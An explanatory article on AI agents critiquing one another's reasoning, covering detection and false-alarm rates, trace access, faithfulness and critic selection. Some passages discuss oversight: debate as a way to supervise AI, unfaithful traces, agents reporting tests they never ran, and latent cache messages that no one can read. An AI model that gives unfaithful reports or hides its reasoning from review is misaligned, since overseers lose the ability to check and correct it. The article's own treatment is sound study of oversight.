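# How one AI agent can critique another's reasoning, and when this improves the result

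## The parts of a critique loop

In a critique loop, one AI agent, the critic, reads the reasoning that another agent, the solver, used to answer a question. The critic points out mistakes, and the answer may change as a result. An agent here means a language model run with its own instructions and its own context (the text it works from), sometimes with tools such as a calculator. The solver and critic can be copies of the same model. Developers build these loops because language models still make mistakes in long chains of reasoning, and a second reader might catch some of them, though catching a mistake doesn't by itself correct the answer.

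### One problem from first answer to revision

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) includes an exchange about how many gems are in a treasure chest. The chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. That makes 140 rubies and 280 emeralds, for a total of 595 gems.

One agent answered 225. Its reasoning trace (the written steps an agent produces on the way to an answer, including tool calls) shows that it called the number of rubies x and wrote the number of emeralds as 2(x − 35). It then summed everything to 3x + 105 and tried values of x until it settled on 40. The agent made two mistakes. It guessed the number of rubies, which the problem fixes at 140, and it included the 35 in the expression for emeralds, where it doesn't belong.

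A critique is a message about the quality of a piece of reasoning. It can be just a verdict or a score, or it can locate the error, explain it and propose a correction. A good critique of this trace would point out both mistakes. No agent in this exchange had the job of critic. A second agent had solved the problem correctly, and the procedure pasted its whole solution into the first agent's context with a request for an updated response. This was the feedback channel, the route by which a critique reaches the solver or the group's decision.

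Systems with a dedicated critic give it written instructions. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) instructs its critic to be strict and skeptical, without assuming that the answer is right or wrong. The critic must flag only specific factual mistakes or logical fallacies, and report that there are no errors if it finds none. It may not give a new answer, so the solver makes any corrections.

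In the chest problem, the first agent read the correct solution and adopted its figure of 140 rubies, but still miscalculated the emeralds as 2 × 140 − 35 = 245, for a total of 560. This was uptake without repair, because the agent changed its answer after a critique but the new answer was also wrong. It reached the correct total of 595 only after another exchange.

### What critique is not

The simplest alternative is a majority vote, in which several agents answer independently and the most common answer wins. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) treats this as a debate with zero rounds. Multi-agent debate adds rounds in which each agent receives the others' latest responses and answers again, and a vote typically settles the result. Three agents that answered 225, 595 and 595 would get the chest right by voting, even if none of them had noticed the problem with the emeralds. If two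 had made the same mistake, the vote would have returned it. Since a debate usually includes a vote, the fact that a debate beats a single agent doesn't show that the critique helped.

In self-correction, an agent revises its own answer without seeing anyone else's. Self-correction is hard to separate from critique in practice because many critics are copies of the solver started with a fresh context. Such a copy is a second agent, but it isn't very independent of the solver.

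A judge model grades answers or picks the better of two. It differs from a critic in where its output goes, which might be a leaderboard or a training run rather than the solver. A judge becomes a critic when the solver receives its grade with a request to revise.

A critique loop can also include automatic checks. A unit test, for example, runs a piece of code on a known input and compares the output with the expected one, without needing a language model's judgment. Where such a check exists, it is usually the one to trust, but only for what it covers. *Detection Is Not Enough* (Hegde, 2026) gives an example from Llama-2-7B, a small, older open model. A woman's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at $2 each. To find her daily earnings, the model wrote: 16 × 3 = 48, 48 − 3 = 45, 45 − 4 = 41, 2 × 41 = 82. Every equation is true, so an arithmetic checker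 passes the trace, but the correct answer is 18. The error is in the plan, which multiplies the eggs laid by the eggs eaten, and a reader has to compare the steps with the question to find it.

Systems often combine checks with critics, which makes it hard to tell which of them improved the result. *Precise but Uncoupled* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates review before the group submits an answer from a retry after an outside evaluator has rejected one. In the retry, the solver already knows that something is wrong, which is valuable information that the critic did not provide.

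### Where the idea came from

In *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, March 2023), a single model wrote a draft, commented on it and rewrote it, for up to four rounds. The models tested have long been superseded. The gains were large on open-ended tasks. GPT-4's preference score for dialogue responses rose from 25.4% to 74.6%. The mathematics score barely changed, from 92.9% to 93.1%, because in 94% of instances ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good. When an outside source could identify the wrong answers, the gain in mathematics rose to five points or more.

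Multi-agent debate followed in May. Du and colleagues reported that three copies of ChatGPT debating for two rounds scored 85% on grade-school math word problems from the GSM8K benchmark. A single agent scored 77%, a single agent reflecting on its own answer 75%, and a majority vote 81%. Debate's lead over the vote was about the same size as the margins of error, which were around four points. On six-number arithmetic the lead was much wider, 81.8% to 69%.

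In October 2023, Huang, Chen and colleagues published *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, which tested whether models could improve their answers by reviewing them without outside feedback. They called this intrinsic self-correction. GPT-4's accuracy on 200 GSM8K problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of revision and 89.0% after two. Earlier papers had reported gains from similar procedures, but Huang and colleagues traced these to the experimenters' use of the correct answers to decide when to stop revising. With that help, GPT-4's accuracy rose to 97.5%. So the model could sometimes fix a wrong answer, but it could not identify which answers were already right. They also challenged a *Self-Refine* result on a task of writing sentences that include a long list of required concepts. When they put the full instructions in the first prompt, the model scored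 81.8% without any revision, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1%.

Newer results differ on some of these points. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) planted errors in reasoning traces and had the model continue from them. Qwen3-4B, a small open model trained to reason at length, still solved 77% of the GSM8K problems. Recovering mid-solution differs from reviewing a finished solution, but this result does not fit the view that models cannot detect errors in their own traces. Debate has also lost its effect on easy problems. *Detection Without Correction* (Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade, 2026) reran the 2023 debate prompts on GSM8K with the newer gpt-4.1, and accuracy stayed within 0.7 points of its starting value.

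Debate also has an older meaning and a different aim in AI safety. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a zero-sum game in which two agents answer a question, then take turns making short statements to persuade a human judge who may know far less than they do. Their central claim, which they present as an empirical question, is that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie. They hope this would let the judge supervise systems whose work is too difficult to check directly. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate with weaker language models as judges. Debate helped the judge when the debaters could read an article that the judge could not. On most other tasks, it gave little or no advantage over the judge answering alone. They state that they were studying oversight, not a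 way for models to improve their own answers, so their results provide little evidence about whether critique makes a group of agents more accurate.

### Counting gains and losses

Suppose a solver gets a share p of its questions right on the first try. A single round of critique can change that number only through these rates:

- d, the detection rate: the share of wrong answers that the critic flags.
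- f, the false-alarm rate: the share of right answers that the critic flags anyway.
- u, uptake: the share of flagged answers that the solver then changes.
- r: the share of changed wrong answers that become right.
- b: the share of changed right answers that become wrong.

Multiplying along each path gives the repairs and the damage, and the difference is what the loop is worth:

change in accuracy = (1 − p)·d·u·r − p·f·u·b

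Take an invented critic with d = 0.6, f = 0.1, u = 0.5, r = 2/3 and b = 1, and attach it to two solvers, one that is right 60% of the time and one that is right 90% of the time. Per 100 questions:

| Invented example | p = 0.6 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong first answers | 40 | 10 |
| … flagged | 24 | 6 |
| … changed | 12 | 3 |
| … repaired | 8 | 2 |
| Right first answers | 60 | 90 |
| … flagged | 6 | 9 |
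| … changed, and now wrong | 3 | 4.5 |
| Change in accuracy | +5 points | −2.5 points |

The critic has the same rates of missed errors and false alarms in both columns, but it helps the weaker solver and harms the stronger one, because the stronger solver leaves fewer errors to find and more right answers to spoil. Critic precision, the share of flags that point to a real error, drops from 24 in 30 for the weaker solver to 6 in 15 for the stronger one. With these numbers, the critic switches from helping to harming at p = 0.8. Uptake doesn't affect this crossover, since u multiplies both terms, but a more compliant solver sees a larger benefit or harm, depending on the critic.

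Hegde derives the same condition in terms of the critic's precision. If a retry repairs a flagged wrong answer at rate R and damages a flagged right one at rate D, retrying flagged answers improves accuracy only when the critic's precision exceeds D/(R + D). For the invented critic, R is 1/3 and D is 1/2, so the threshold is 0.6, which equals its precision at p = 0.8.

Real models show the same pattern. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) splits accuracy after self-correction into the chance of keeping a right answer and the chance of fixing a wrong one, which in the letters above are 1 − f·u·b and d·u·r. Llama3-8B, a small open model, started at 71.0% on GSM8K. It spoiled 8.3% of its right answers, fixed 44.9% of its wrong ones and ended at 78.1%. GPT-4 Turbo spoiled only 3.2% of its right answers but still fell from 93.6% to 92.1%, because it had so few wrong answers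 to fix. The prompt in this comparison only asked the question again. When told to look for errors, Llama3-8B fixed slightly more of its wrong answers (47.9%) but spoiled 22.3% of its right ones. With those rates, the formula gives a final accuracy of about 69%, below where the model started.

When a mathematics problem has a single correct answer, b is 1 almost by definition, since any other answer is wrong. It can be lower elsewhere. In *LEDGE* (2026), where a critic triggers edits to generated images, 23 of the 65 correct images that the system edited got worse, so b was about 0.35. The share r is harder to guess because it varies widely. Nilayam and colleagues found that 53% to 94% of changed answers ended up wrong, whereas in *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026), 80% to 97% of flagged errors were fixed when the critique included the correct reference fact.

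A critique loop can't repair errors that the critic misses, so those errors limit its accuracy. *Don't Read the Log* (2026) makes this point for agents that generate video, where a failed clip that passes the first check never enters the repair loop. The invented critic misses 16 of the 40 wrong answers at p = 0.6, so accuracy could not exceed 84% even with flawless repair and no false alarms.

The formula uses the same u for true and false flags, but solvers may not respond to both at the same rate. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026), a model reviewed its own solutions to 100 olympiad problems. The solver changed 32 of the 41 wrong answers that the review flagged, but only 3 of the 18 right ones, all three to wrong answers. Accuracy rose by six points, which is not statistically significant at this sample size. If the solver had changed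 all 18 to wrong answers, accuracy would have dropped by nine points. When uptake differs like this, each term needs its own u. Anyone who looked only at the final answers would credit the critic with a gain that depended on the solver keeping most of the right answers that were flagged.

Final accuracy reflects only the difference between how many wrong answers a loop corrects and how many right ones it ruins. A loop that corrects ten answers and ruins nine changes final accuracy by the same amount as one that corrects one and ruins none. *Beyond Final Accuracy* (2026) measures correction of wrong answers and preservation of right ones separately, and adds a control in which agents revise without receiving any message. Measuring the two separately requires knowing which first answers were right, and working systems often have no record of this. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team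 of Rivals* (2026) describes a system with several layers of critics and reports that errors got past all of them in 7.9% of 522 sessions. It gives no figure for false alarms because nobody could establish afterwards whether the code had been correct before the critics asked for changes.

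## What the critic can see of another agent's reasoning

A critic's detection and false-alarm rates depend partly on how much of the solver's work it can read. It may see only the final answer, the answer with a written explanation, a summary of the reasoning trace, the full trace, or the full trace with every tool call and result. A few experimental systems pass one model's internal state to another instead of text. In experiments, weak critics often do worse when they can read more, because a fluent argument for a wrong answer leads them to accept it.

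### Levels of access

A critic that sees only the final answer has to read just a few tokens beyond the question. It can solve the problem itself and compare, or check whether the answer is plausible. In the duck-egg problem above, the solver's answer was $82 a day. A critic can reject this without seeing the work, because all 16 eggs at $2 each would bring in only $32. But it can't tell the solver where the mistake is. A critic that can neither solve the problem nor test the answer can only judge whether the answer looks familiar.

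A written explanation is text that the solver composes for a reader, often a few hundred tokens long. The critic can see mistakes in the plan and the arithmetic, such as the solver's 16 × 3, if the solver includes those steps. Omissions are harder to spot. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) planted errors in reasoning chains about images and asked six models that can read images to find them, and omissions were the hardest type to find. Detection of omissions was 31% with a generic prompt and 79% with a prompt that set out the types of error, and both prompts led to false alarms on 20% of the clean chains. A prompt aimed at omissions raised detection to 90%, but false alarms rose to 50%.

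A summary uses less of the critic's context than the full trace, but another model has to read the whole trace to write it. A natural summary of the duck-egg trace would be that the solver subtracted the eggs the woman uses and multiplied the rest by the price, which describes the right method and hides the error. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) warns that summaries may remove hedging, backtracking and self-correction and make the reasoning look more coherent than it was, but it did not measure how often this happens.

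A summary of an agent's reasoning could omit a clue that would help a critic find an error. In an example from *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026), the small open model Qwen3-8B was asked when Toyota first came to the United States. It answered 1958, but the correct answer was 1957. Its trace included the possibility that some sources give 1957 for the first import, so a critic with the full text would know what to look up. A short summary might keep only 1958. Some systems shorten the reasoning drastically, to 140 tokens per peer in one debate experiment.

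The full trace contains the solver's doubts and abandoned attempts, and sometimes a better answer than the one it gave. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) pressed the open model Qwen3-32B over several turns to change its answer. On one set of multiple-choice questions, the trace still arrived at the right option in 50.7% of the cases where the model first gave in (95% confidence interval 39% to 62%). A critic that reads only answers might notice that the new answer is wrong, but not that the solver had already found the right one. Grade-school math problems were an exception, because in those the chain of numbers is itself the answer.

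The system has to store and transmit every token of a full trace, and the critic has to follow it. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) counts length, repetition and backtracking as obstacles for a reader. It also tests legibility directly by having a weaker model continue from part of a stronger model's trace. Backtracking makes a trace harder to follow, but it also reveals where the solver was unsure.

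Tool calls show a critic what an agent did as well as what it wrote, if the system logs each call with its inputs and result. The critic can then catch an agent that reports passing tests it never ran or misreads an error message. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026) improves the software around coding agents by studying logs of their runs, in which the evidence is scattered across millions of tokens. It stores each message in its own file, and a reviewing agent searches the files with command-line tools and writes a report on each task. A later agent can check the report's claims against the original traces, which stay available. This seems like the right design for long tasks, because the critic can start from a short report without losing access to the evidence.

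### What commercial models and A2A expose

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can record every token it generates. With a commercial model, the provider decides what to return, and Anthropic now returns less of the reasoning than it used to. According to the October 2025 version of Anthropic's *extended thinking* guide, Claude Sonnet 3.7 returned its full thinking, while the Claude 4 models returned a summary written by a different model. In rare cases, customers who needed the full text could ask the sales team for it. According to Anthropic's *Thinking* guide from late 2026, no setting returns the raw chain of thought.

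Developers can request a summary of a Claude model's reasoning. If they don't, recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 return an empty text field with a signature, which is an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. The developer sends the signature back with the next message, and Anthropic's server decrypts it so that the model can build on its earlier reasoning. A Claude model that reviews its own answer in the same conversation may therefore have access to reasoning that the developer can't show to a separate critic. Anthropic says it summarizes reasoning to prevent misuse, and several of its models may refuse to write out their internal reasoning in the answer.

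A critic of such a solver has to rely on the summary, any working the solver includes in its answer, and the tool calls. When the developer's own software runs the tools, it can log the calls and results even though the thinking is encrypted. Anthropic is also testing a setting that returns short progress updates between tool calls. In one of its examples, the model reports finding that a retry function never refreshes an expired token and says it is about to edit the file. A critic with the log could open that file and check the claim about the function.

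An agent that belongs to another company may reveal even less. Agent2Agent (A2A), an open standard that Google published in April 2025, lets agents from different vendors delegate work to one another. The A2A Project's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol* page describes it as meant for "independent, potentially opaque AI agent systems". Version 1.0 dates from March 2026. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, explains that an agent gets messages, the state of the task (such as working, completed or failed), the artifacts the task produced, and a card that describes what the other agent can do. It doesn't get the other agent's tools, memory, model or internal plan.

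The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* deliberately lets agents work together without needing to share their thoughts, plans or tool implementations, a principle it calls opaque execution. Messages can carry text and structured data, so an agent could attach its derivation, but a critic can't count on it. It is best to ask an outside agent for checkable reasoning at the start, as part of the task, because A2A rejects messages to a task that has already finished.

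### Does the trace help the critic find errors?

Tu and colleagues tested this. Qwen3-8B answered 500 factual questions from the Natural Questions benchmark, 23.2% of them correctly. Ten judge models then decided whether each answer was correct, once from the question and answer alone and once with the reasoning trace as well. The table shows detection and false-alarm rates for four of the judges, calculated from the study's results.

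| Judge | Detection, answer only | Detection, with trace | False alarms, answer only | False alarms, with trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 14% | 16% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 70% | 71% | 11% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 55% | 77% | 9% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71% | 92% | 9% | 44% |

Qwen3-8B, the weakest judge, caught half of the wrong answers without the trace and only a seventh with it. One trace it read, about a Green Day music video, shows how a trace can make a wrong answer persuasive. The solver assigned the song to the wrong album, built a coherent story on that mistake, and named the wrong woman. Each later step fits the one before, so a reader who doesn't know the album has nothing to object to.

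With the trace, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found most of the errors it had previously missed, but it also rejected 44% of the right answers. That did little harm here because there were few right answers to reject. If the same rates held for a solver that is right 90% of the time, the judge would flag about 9 wrong answers and 40 right ones per 100 questions. Fewer than one flag in five would be correct, compared with almost half without the trace.

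On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, Qwen3-8B's agreement with the truth rose from 75.2% without the trace to 94.6% with it. But 94% of the answers were right, so a judge that accepted every answer would have scored 94.0%. Qwen3-8B caught 18 of the 30 wrong answers without the trace and only 4 with it. Tu and colleagues regard the improvement as an illusion, and I agree as far as finding errors is concerned. The judge that saw the trace might still be more useful in a critique loop, because it raised far fewer false alarms. It flagged 5 answers, 4 of which were wrong, while the judge that saw only the answers flagged 130, of which 112 were right.

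Stronger solvers make the problem worse. When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the reasoning traces, every judge accepted more answers after reading the traces. Tu and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning looks plausible even when the answer is wrong.

They also tested how much a trace's style affects the judges. They inserted four true but irrelevant statements, such as one about the length of the Earth's orbit, at the start of each trace. This left the argument intact, but GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 48.6% to 18.4%, and Qwen3-8B's from 91.0% to 61.0%. Putting the same statements at the end lowered the rates much less, to 39.2% and 86.0%. When all four statements at the start were false, Qwen3-8B's rate fell further, to 47.6%, but GPT-4o's was 23.4%, slightly higher than with the true ones. These results suggest that the judges were not checking the argument step by step.

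Reviewing in a fresh context is a common remedy for a model's bias toward its own answers, but in these experiments it made little difference when the new context still contained the trace. In a separate run on Natural Questions, Qwen3-8B accepted 61.4% of its own answers when it judged them immediately, and 61.7% when it judged them as an outside reader with the trace. Removing the trace lowered this to 53.7%. The 14-billion-parameter version showed a similar pattern, but the 32-billion-parameter version accepted more than 79% in every condition.

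These judges had to give a verdict immediately, without any reasoning of their own. A critic that works through the problem first may be harder to persuade, so the numbers probably shouldn't be applied to current reasoning models.

Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, used newer models and harder questions. They asked GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for numbered solutions to 79 physics questions from the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam, which produced 237 solutions. Because the models wrote these solutions on request, they are explanations rather than the models' private thinking. Physicists and two language models looked for the first false step in each solution, and the lead author resolved disagreements. Of the 237 solutions, 130 were sound, 83 had a wrong final answer, and 24 reached the right answer through a faulty argument.

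Eight models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, then read the solutions as critics. Their average balanced accuracy (the mean of the share of faulty solutions flagged and the share of sound solutions passed) was 0.637, where guessing gives 0.5. It rose to 0.796 when they also received the correct final answer. Almost all of the improvement came from solutions with a wrong final answer, where detection rose by 30 percentage points. On the 24 faulty solutions with a correct final answer, detection fell by 8 points, a change that could be due to chance. Knowing the answer therefore did not measurably help the critics check the argument.

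In a follow-up experiment with seven of the critics, Yeadon and colleagues left the solutions unchanged but gave the critics false answer keys. When the key matched a faulty solution's wrong conclusion, the critics flagged the solution 66 points less often than with the true answer and 39 points less often than with no answer. When the key contradicted a sound solution, flags rose by 58 points. In 83% of those new flags, the critic placed the supposed error in an interior step of the reasoning. So a critic may appear to locate an error when it has only noticed that the conclusion doesn't match its answer key.

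Answer keys are sometimes wrong. Yeadon and colleagues found a wrong or unphysical reference answer in 16 of the 99 questions they reviewed closely. People also find it hard to locate errors. In a pilot with six human annotators, pairs agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on which step contained the first error.

Neither experiment justifies a general rule that critics should see everything. Yeadon and colleagues cite a study by Algaba and colleagues (2026), which found that how much summaries and traces helped a reader predict correctness depended heavily on the reader's strength and on whether it could see the prompt. A sensible test is to run the critic with and without the trace on questions with known answers, and to count missed errors and false alarms separately.

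### When the trace isn't how the model got its answer

A trace is faithful if it reflects the internal computation that produced the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* applies the same definition to single steps, under the term mechanistic faithfulness. Faithfulness is different from validity, which is whether the steps are true and support the conclusion. If a model recalled an answer from its training data and then wrote a flawless proof of it, the proof would be valid but unfaithful, because the model had not used it to get the answer.

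There is good evidence that traces are often unfaithful. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) used the internal states of nine open-weight models to estimate when each had settled on an answer. That point often didn't match where the answer appeared in the trace. In the most common mismatch, the model kept writing reasoning after it had settled. The method captures when a model commits to an answer, not everything it represents about the problem, and the models were fairly small (7 to 32 billion parameters).

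*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) looked at open-weight models that had followed a misleading hint. In 55.4% of the cases where the thinking text acknowledged the hint's influence, the answer text did not. In 11.8% of all the influenced cases, neither text acknowledged it. A critic that could read the thinking text would catch many cases that the answer doesn't reveal, but not all of them.

A critic can still check an argument. If a solver writes that 16 − 3 − 4 = 9 and 9 × 2 = 18, the critic can confirm that $18 is right, whatever went on inside the model. The trace only has to contain enough to support the answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) tests this by giving the trace to a second model, which has to follow it exactly, without assumptions or outside knowledge, and report the answer it leads to. If the trace doesn't lead to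 one, the second model replies that it found no answer.

Unfaithfulness does cause trouble when the critic finds an error and concludes that the answer is wrong. In Yeadon and colleagues' data, 24 of the 154 solutions with right answers contained a faulty argument. A critic that flags one of these has read the argument correctly, but the flag counts as a false alarm in the previous section's terms because the answer was right. If the solver then changes its answer, the result gets worse even though the critique was correct.

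*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) shows that a model can answer correctly without producing a valid argument. Models were trained on synthetic grade-school math problems whose solution traces a program could check. Some learned from traces that belonged to unrelated problems. These models never produced a valid trace, but still correctly answered 82% of problems like those in their training. With normal training, right answers and valid traces nearly coincided on familiar problems, but coincided less as the problems became harder than those in training. This mismatch is a problem for critics because people most want them for hard problems.

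An unfaithful trace also can't be trusted as a report of what the solver did or why. If the trace includes a claim that the solver checked a source or ran a test, the critic can't confirm it by logic alone and needs the tool log. If the answer didn't come from the step the critic objects to, correcting that step may not change the answer.

### Agents that hold different information

Sometimes neither agent has all the information, and a critic may flag a correct step only because it doesn't know something the solver knows. Peng, Ma and colleagues (2025) built a game in which two agents have to combine what they know (*Communication and Verification in LLM Agents towards Collaboration under Information Asymmetry*). The agents sit on opposite sides of a table and place objects into four bins. One clue gives the bin for a single object, and the others describe how pairs of objects relate, for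 example that two belong in the same bin or on the same diagonal. Together the clues determine one solution, but each agent has only some of them and can reach only part of the table.

On each turn, an agent moves an object, shares a clue, asks about an object, or passes. Peng and colleagues trained small open models on example games under four sets of rules about who may ask and share, then tested them on 300 new games with four to six objects. They also added a verifier, which is a program rather than a language model. The agent proposes four actions, and the verifier picks the first that is consistent with the game's rules, the conversation so far, and the clues the agent knows or could deduce. For example, if A and B share a row, and B and C share a row, the verifier works out that A and C share a row. The table gives the share of games solved by two copies of Llama-3.1-8B.

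| What the agents may do | No verifier | With verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Ask and share freely | 58.7% | 89.3% |
| Ask, and share only when asked | 56.7% | 82.7% |
| Share, but not ask | 37.0% | 65.3% |
| Neither | 38.3% | 54.3% |
| Neither, and no written reasoning | 84.7% | 94.3% |

The verifier helped in every row, mostly by reducing moves that broke a known clue. Among agents that could ask and share, these moves fell from 28.2% to 14.1% of all steps, while wrong guesses fell only from 8.6% to 6.1%. This is probably because an agent guesses when it lacks a clue, and a verifier with the same clues has little to check the guess against.

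Asking generally worked better than volunteering information. When agents could share but not ask, they had no way of finding out what their partner needed, and 79% of the clues they shared were redundant. The worst pairing combined an agent that could share but not ask with one that could ask but shared only when asked. The first agent couldn't ask for the second agent's clues, so it never received them, and the pair solved 41% of its games even with the verifier.

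How often agents succeed can be a misleading measure of how well they communicate. In the last row of the table, agents that neither communicated nor wrote out any reasoning solved the most games, which Peng and colleagues attribute to trial and error and to memorized patterns of moves. In games with 30 human partners, silent agents succeeded about as often as agents that could ask and share (91.1% versus 92.2%), but they made nearly twice as many rejected placements, and people found them more confusing.

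The study suggests that a critic should be able to ask what supports a step before calling it wrong. A critic limited to one message can't do this. The evidence is indirect, because the study didn't test critics that read another agent's reasoning.

### Messages without words

Agents normally communicate through text. Before a model writes a word, it has an internal state made up of long lists of numbers, and choosing a word discards most of that information. For every token it reads or writes, the model also stores two sets of numbers at each layer, called keys and values. It uses this store, the key-value cache, to refer back to earlier tokens when it processes later ones. A second model that receives the cache can work with the first model's processed version of the text without reading the text itself.

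*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) introduced a method of this kind called LatentMAS, which needs no additional training. An agent runs the model as usual, but feeds the model's final internal state back in as the next input instead of choosing a word. After a number of these steps, it passes its working memory, or cache, to the next agent, which continues in the same way. The last agent writes the answer in words. *Cache-to-Cache* (2025) connects different models, whose caches aren't normally compatible. After the first model processes the text, a converter transforms its cache into a form the second model can use and merges it with the second model's own cache. The second model then writes its response. Both papers report higher accuracy and efficiency than agents that exchange text.

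These cache messages save generation time but are much larger than text. For each token, Llama-3-8B stores 8 keys and 8 values in each of its 32 layers, and each key or value contains 128 numbers. At two bytes per number, that makes 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes per token. The cache for a 1,000-token trace takes up about 131 megabytes, compared with about four kilobytes for the text.

The larger drawback is that almost nobody can read the message. Any model, person or arithmetic checker can criticize a written trace, but a cache is useful only to a model that it fits or for which somebody has built a converter. Without written steps, a critic can't point to the one that is wrong, and nobody can check the log to find out whether the solver ignored a good objection or never received one. It then becomes very hard to count how often the critic finds real errors, how often it raises false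 alarms and how often the solver acts on its criticism, which leaves only final accuracy to measure. Researchers can recover some information from internal states, as *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* did when it estimated when a model committed to an answer, but this reveals much less than a written argument would.

A critic that starts from the solver's cache also starts from the solver's interpretation of the problem, so it could be less likely to notice a misreading. The two papers report gains for agents working together on an answer, not for one agent critiquing another's. A developer could ask the last agent to write out the reasoning for an outside critic, but that explanation would be written after the fact, and the critic would have no earlier text to compare it with.

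## Choosing a critic that finds errors the solver misses

A critic is worth running only if it catches errors the solver missed. The easiest choice is another copy of the solver's model with a fresh context. A developer could also use a different model, whether weaker than the solver, stronger or about as capable, or train one specifically to criticize. Any of these critics can use tools.

| Critic | What speaks for it | Main drawback |
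|---|---|---|
| Same model, fresh context | Easy to set up; reads the answer as someone else's text | Shares the solver's misconceptions |
| Another model of similar strength | Has different gaps in its knowledge | The gaps overlap more than one would expect |
| Stronger model | Can solve problems that defeat the solver | Could often have answered the question itself |
| Weaker model | Cheap, and checking can be easier than solving | Misses subtle errors and may reject work it can't follow |
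| Trained critic | Has practiced on known errors | Needs costly training data |
| Critic with tools | Brings in evidence from outside the model | Tools test only part of the work |

Several things can help a second agent notice an error the solver missed. It doesn't have to continue a text that already commits it to an answer, and it may not have read the false starts that misled the solver. Models pick their words partly at random, so even a copy of the solver may approach the problem differently. A second agent may also know something the solver doesn't, which is the only one of these advantages a copy lacks.

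### A model's own errors

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) measured how much an error's location affects whether a model corrects it. For example, if the question was what 1 + 1 equals, the sentence "The answer is 3" appeared either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then continued. Everything else stayed the same, so a model that corrected the error only in the user's message must have had the knowledge to correct it in its own reply too.

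The blind spot is one minus the ratio of a model's accuracy when the error is in its own reply to its accuracy when the error is in the user's message. A model that reaches the right answer 15% of the time in the first case and 60% in the second has a blind spot of 75%. Tsui used 286 trivial questions, 1,313 GSM8K problems with planted reasoning errors, and 448 solutions with real errors by language models. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training, and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, so the models could often correct errors that they otherwise left in place.

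Tsui traces this to training data, in which writers rarely catch their own mistakes midway. Most reasoning models, which learn from long traces full of corrections, had a small or even negative blind spot. Qwen3-32B recovered from 89.4% of the errors in its own output with its thinking mode on, but only 4.5% with it off. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was an exception, with a 49% blind spot on the trivial questions but almost none on the hardest set.

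In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, reasoning models often recovered from planted errors without writing that they had found a mistake. The trace then contains a wrong step but a right answer, which can lead an outside critic to flag the answer as wrong.

A smaller experiment by Tsui is probably more relevant to choosing a critic than the 64.5% figure. Tsui put errors that models had made naturally into the user's message, and the same models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models may have lacked the knowledge to catch some of the rest. Moving an error into someone else's text makes a model more willing to correct it, but doesn't give the model knowledge it lacks.

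The name on a text also affects how a critic judges it. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that models rate their own earlier output more favorably than identical output attributed to another model. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), all ten judges gave higher scores to text labeled as their own than to text labeled as another model's. Most judges both raised scores for text labeled as their own and lowered scores for text labeled as another model's, but Claude Opus 4.7 only did the first and GPT-5.5 only did the second. Developers should remove the label, since doing so has no drawback.

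A copy of the solver is still more likely to accept the solver's errors when it doesn't know who made them. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six small open vision models answer questions about medical images, then judge their own and one another's wrong answers in a fresh context, without being told which model had written them. All six were more likely to accept their own errors, with odds ratios between 2.3 and 8.5 after adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were. Those ratios imply that a judge that would accept half of another model's wrong answers would accept 70% to 90% of its own.

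### How often different models make the same mistake

Replacing the copy with another company's model doesn't fully solve this problem, because different models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of every pair of models on each of two public leaderboards. On a leaderboard with 71 models, when both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Choosing randomly among the wrong options would give 33%. On another leaderboard, with 349 open models, the average was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

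On the larger leaderboard, a shared developer raised agreement by 6.6 percentage points and a shared architecture by 7.6. On the smaller one, a shared developer added only 2.2 points. More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even when they had different developers and architectures. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend with a different measure. A critic from another family is therefore a reasonable default, but two strong models can make the same error even when different companies developed them.

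The effect is easy to calculate for a critic that solves the question itself and flags any answer that differs from its own. It misses the solver's error only if it makes the same one. Let m be the chance that the critic is also wrong when the solver is wrong, and s the chance that two wrong answers match. Then:

detection rate = 1 − m·s

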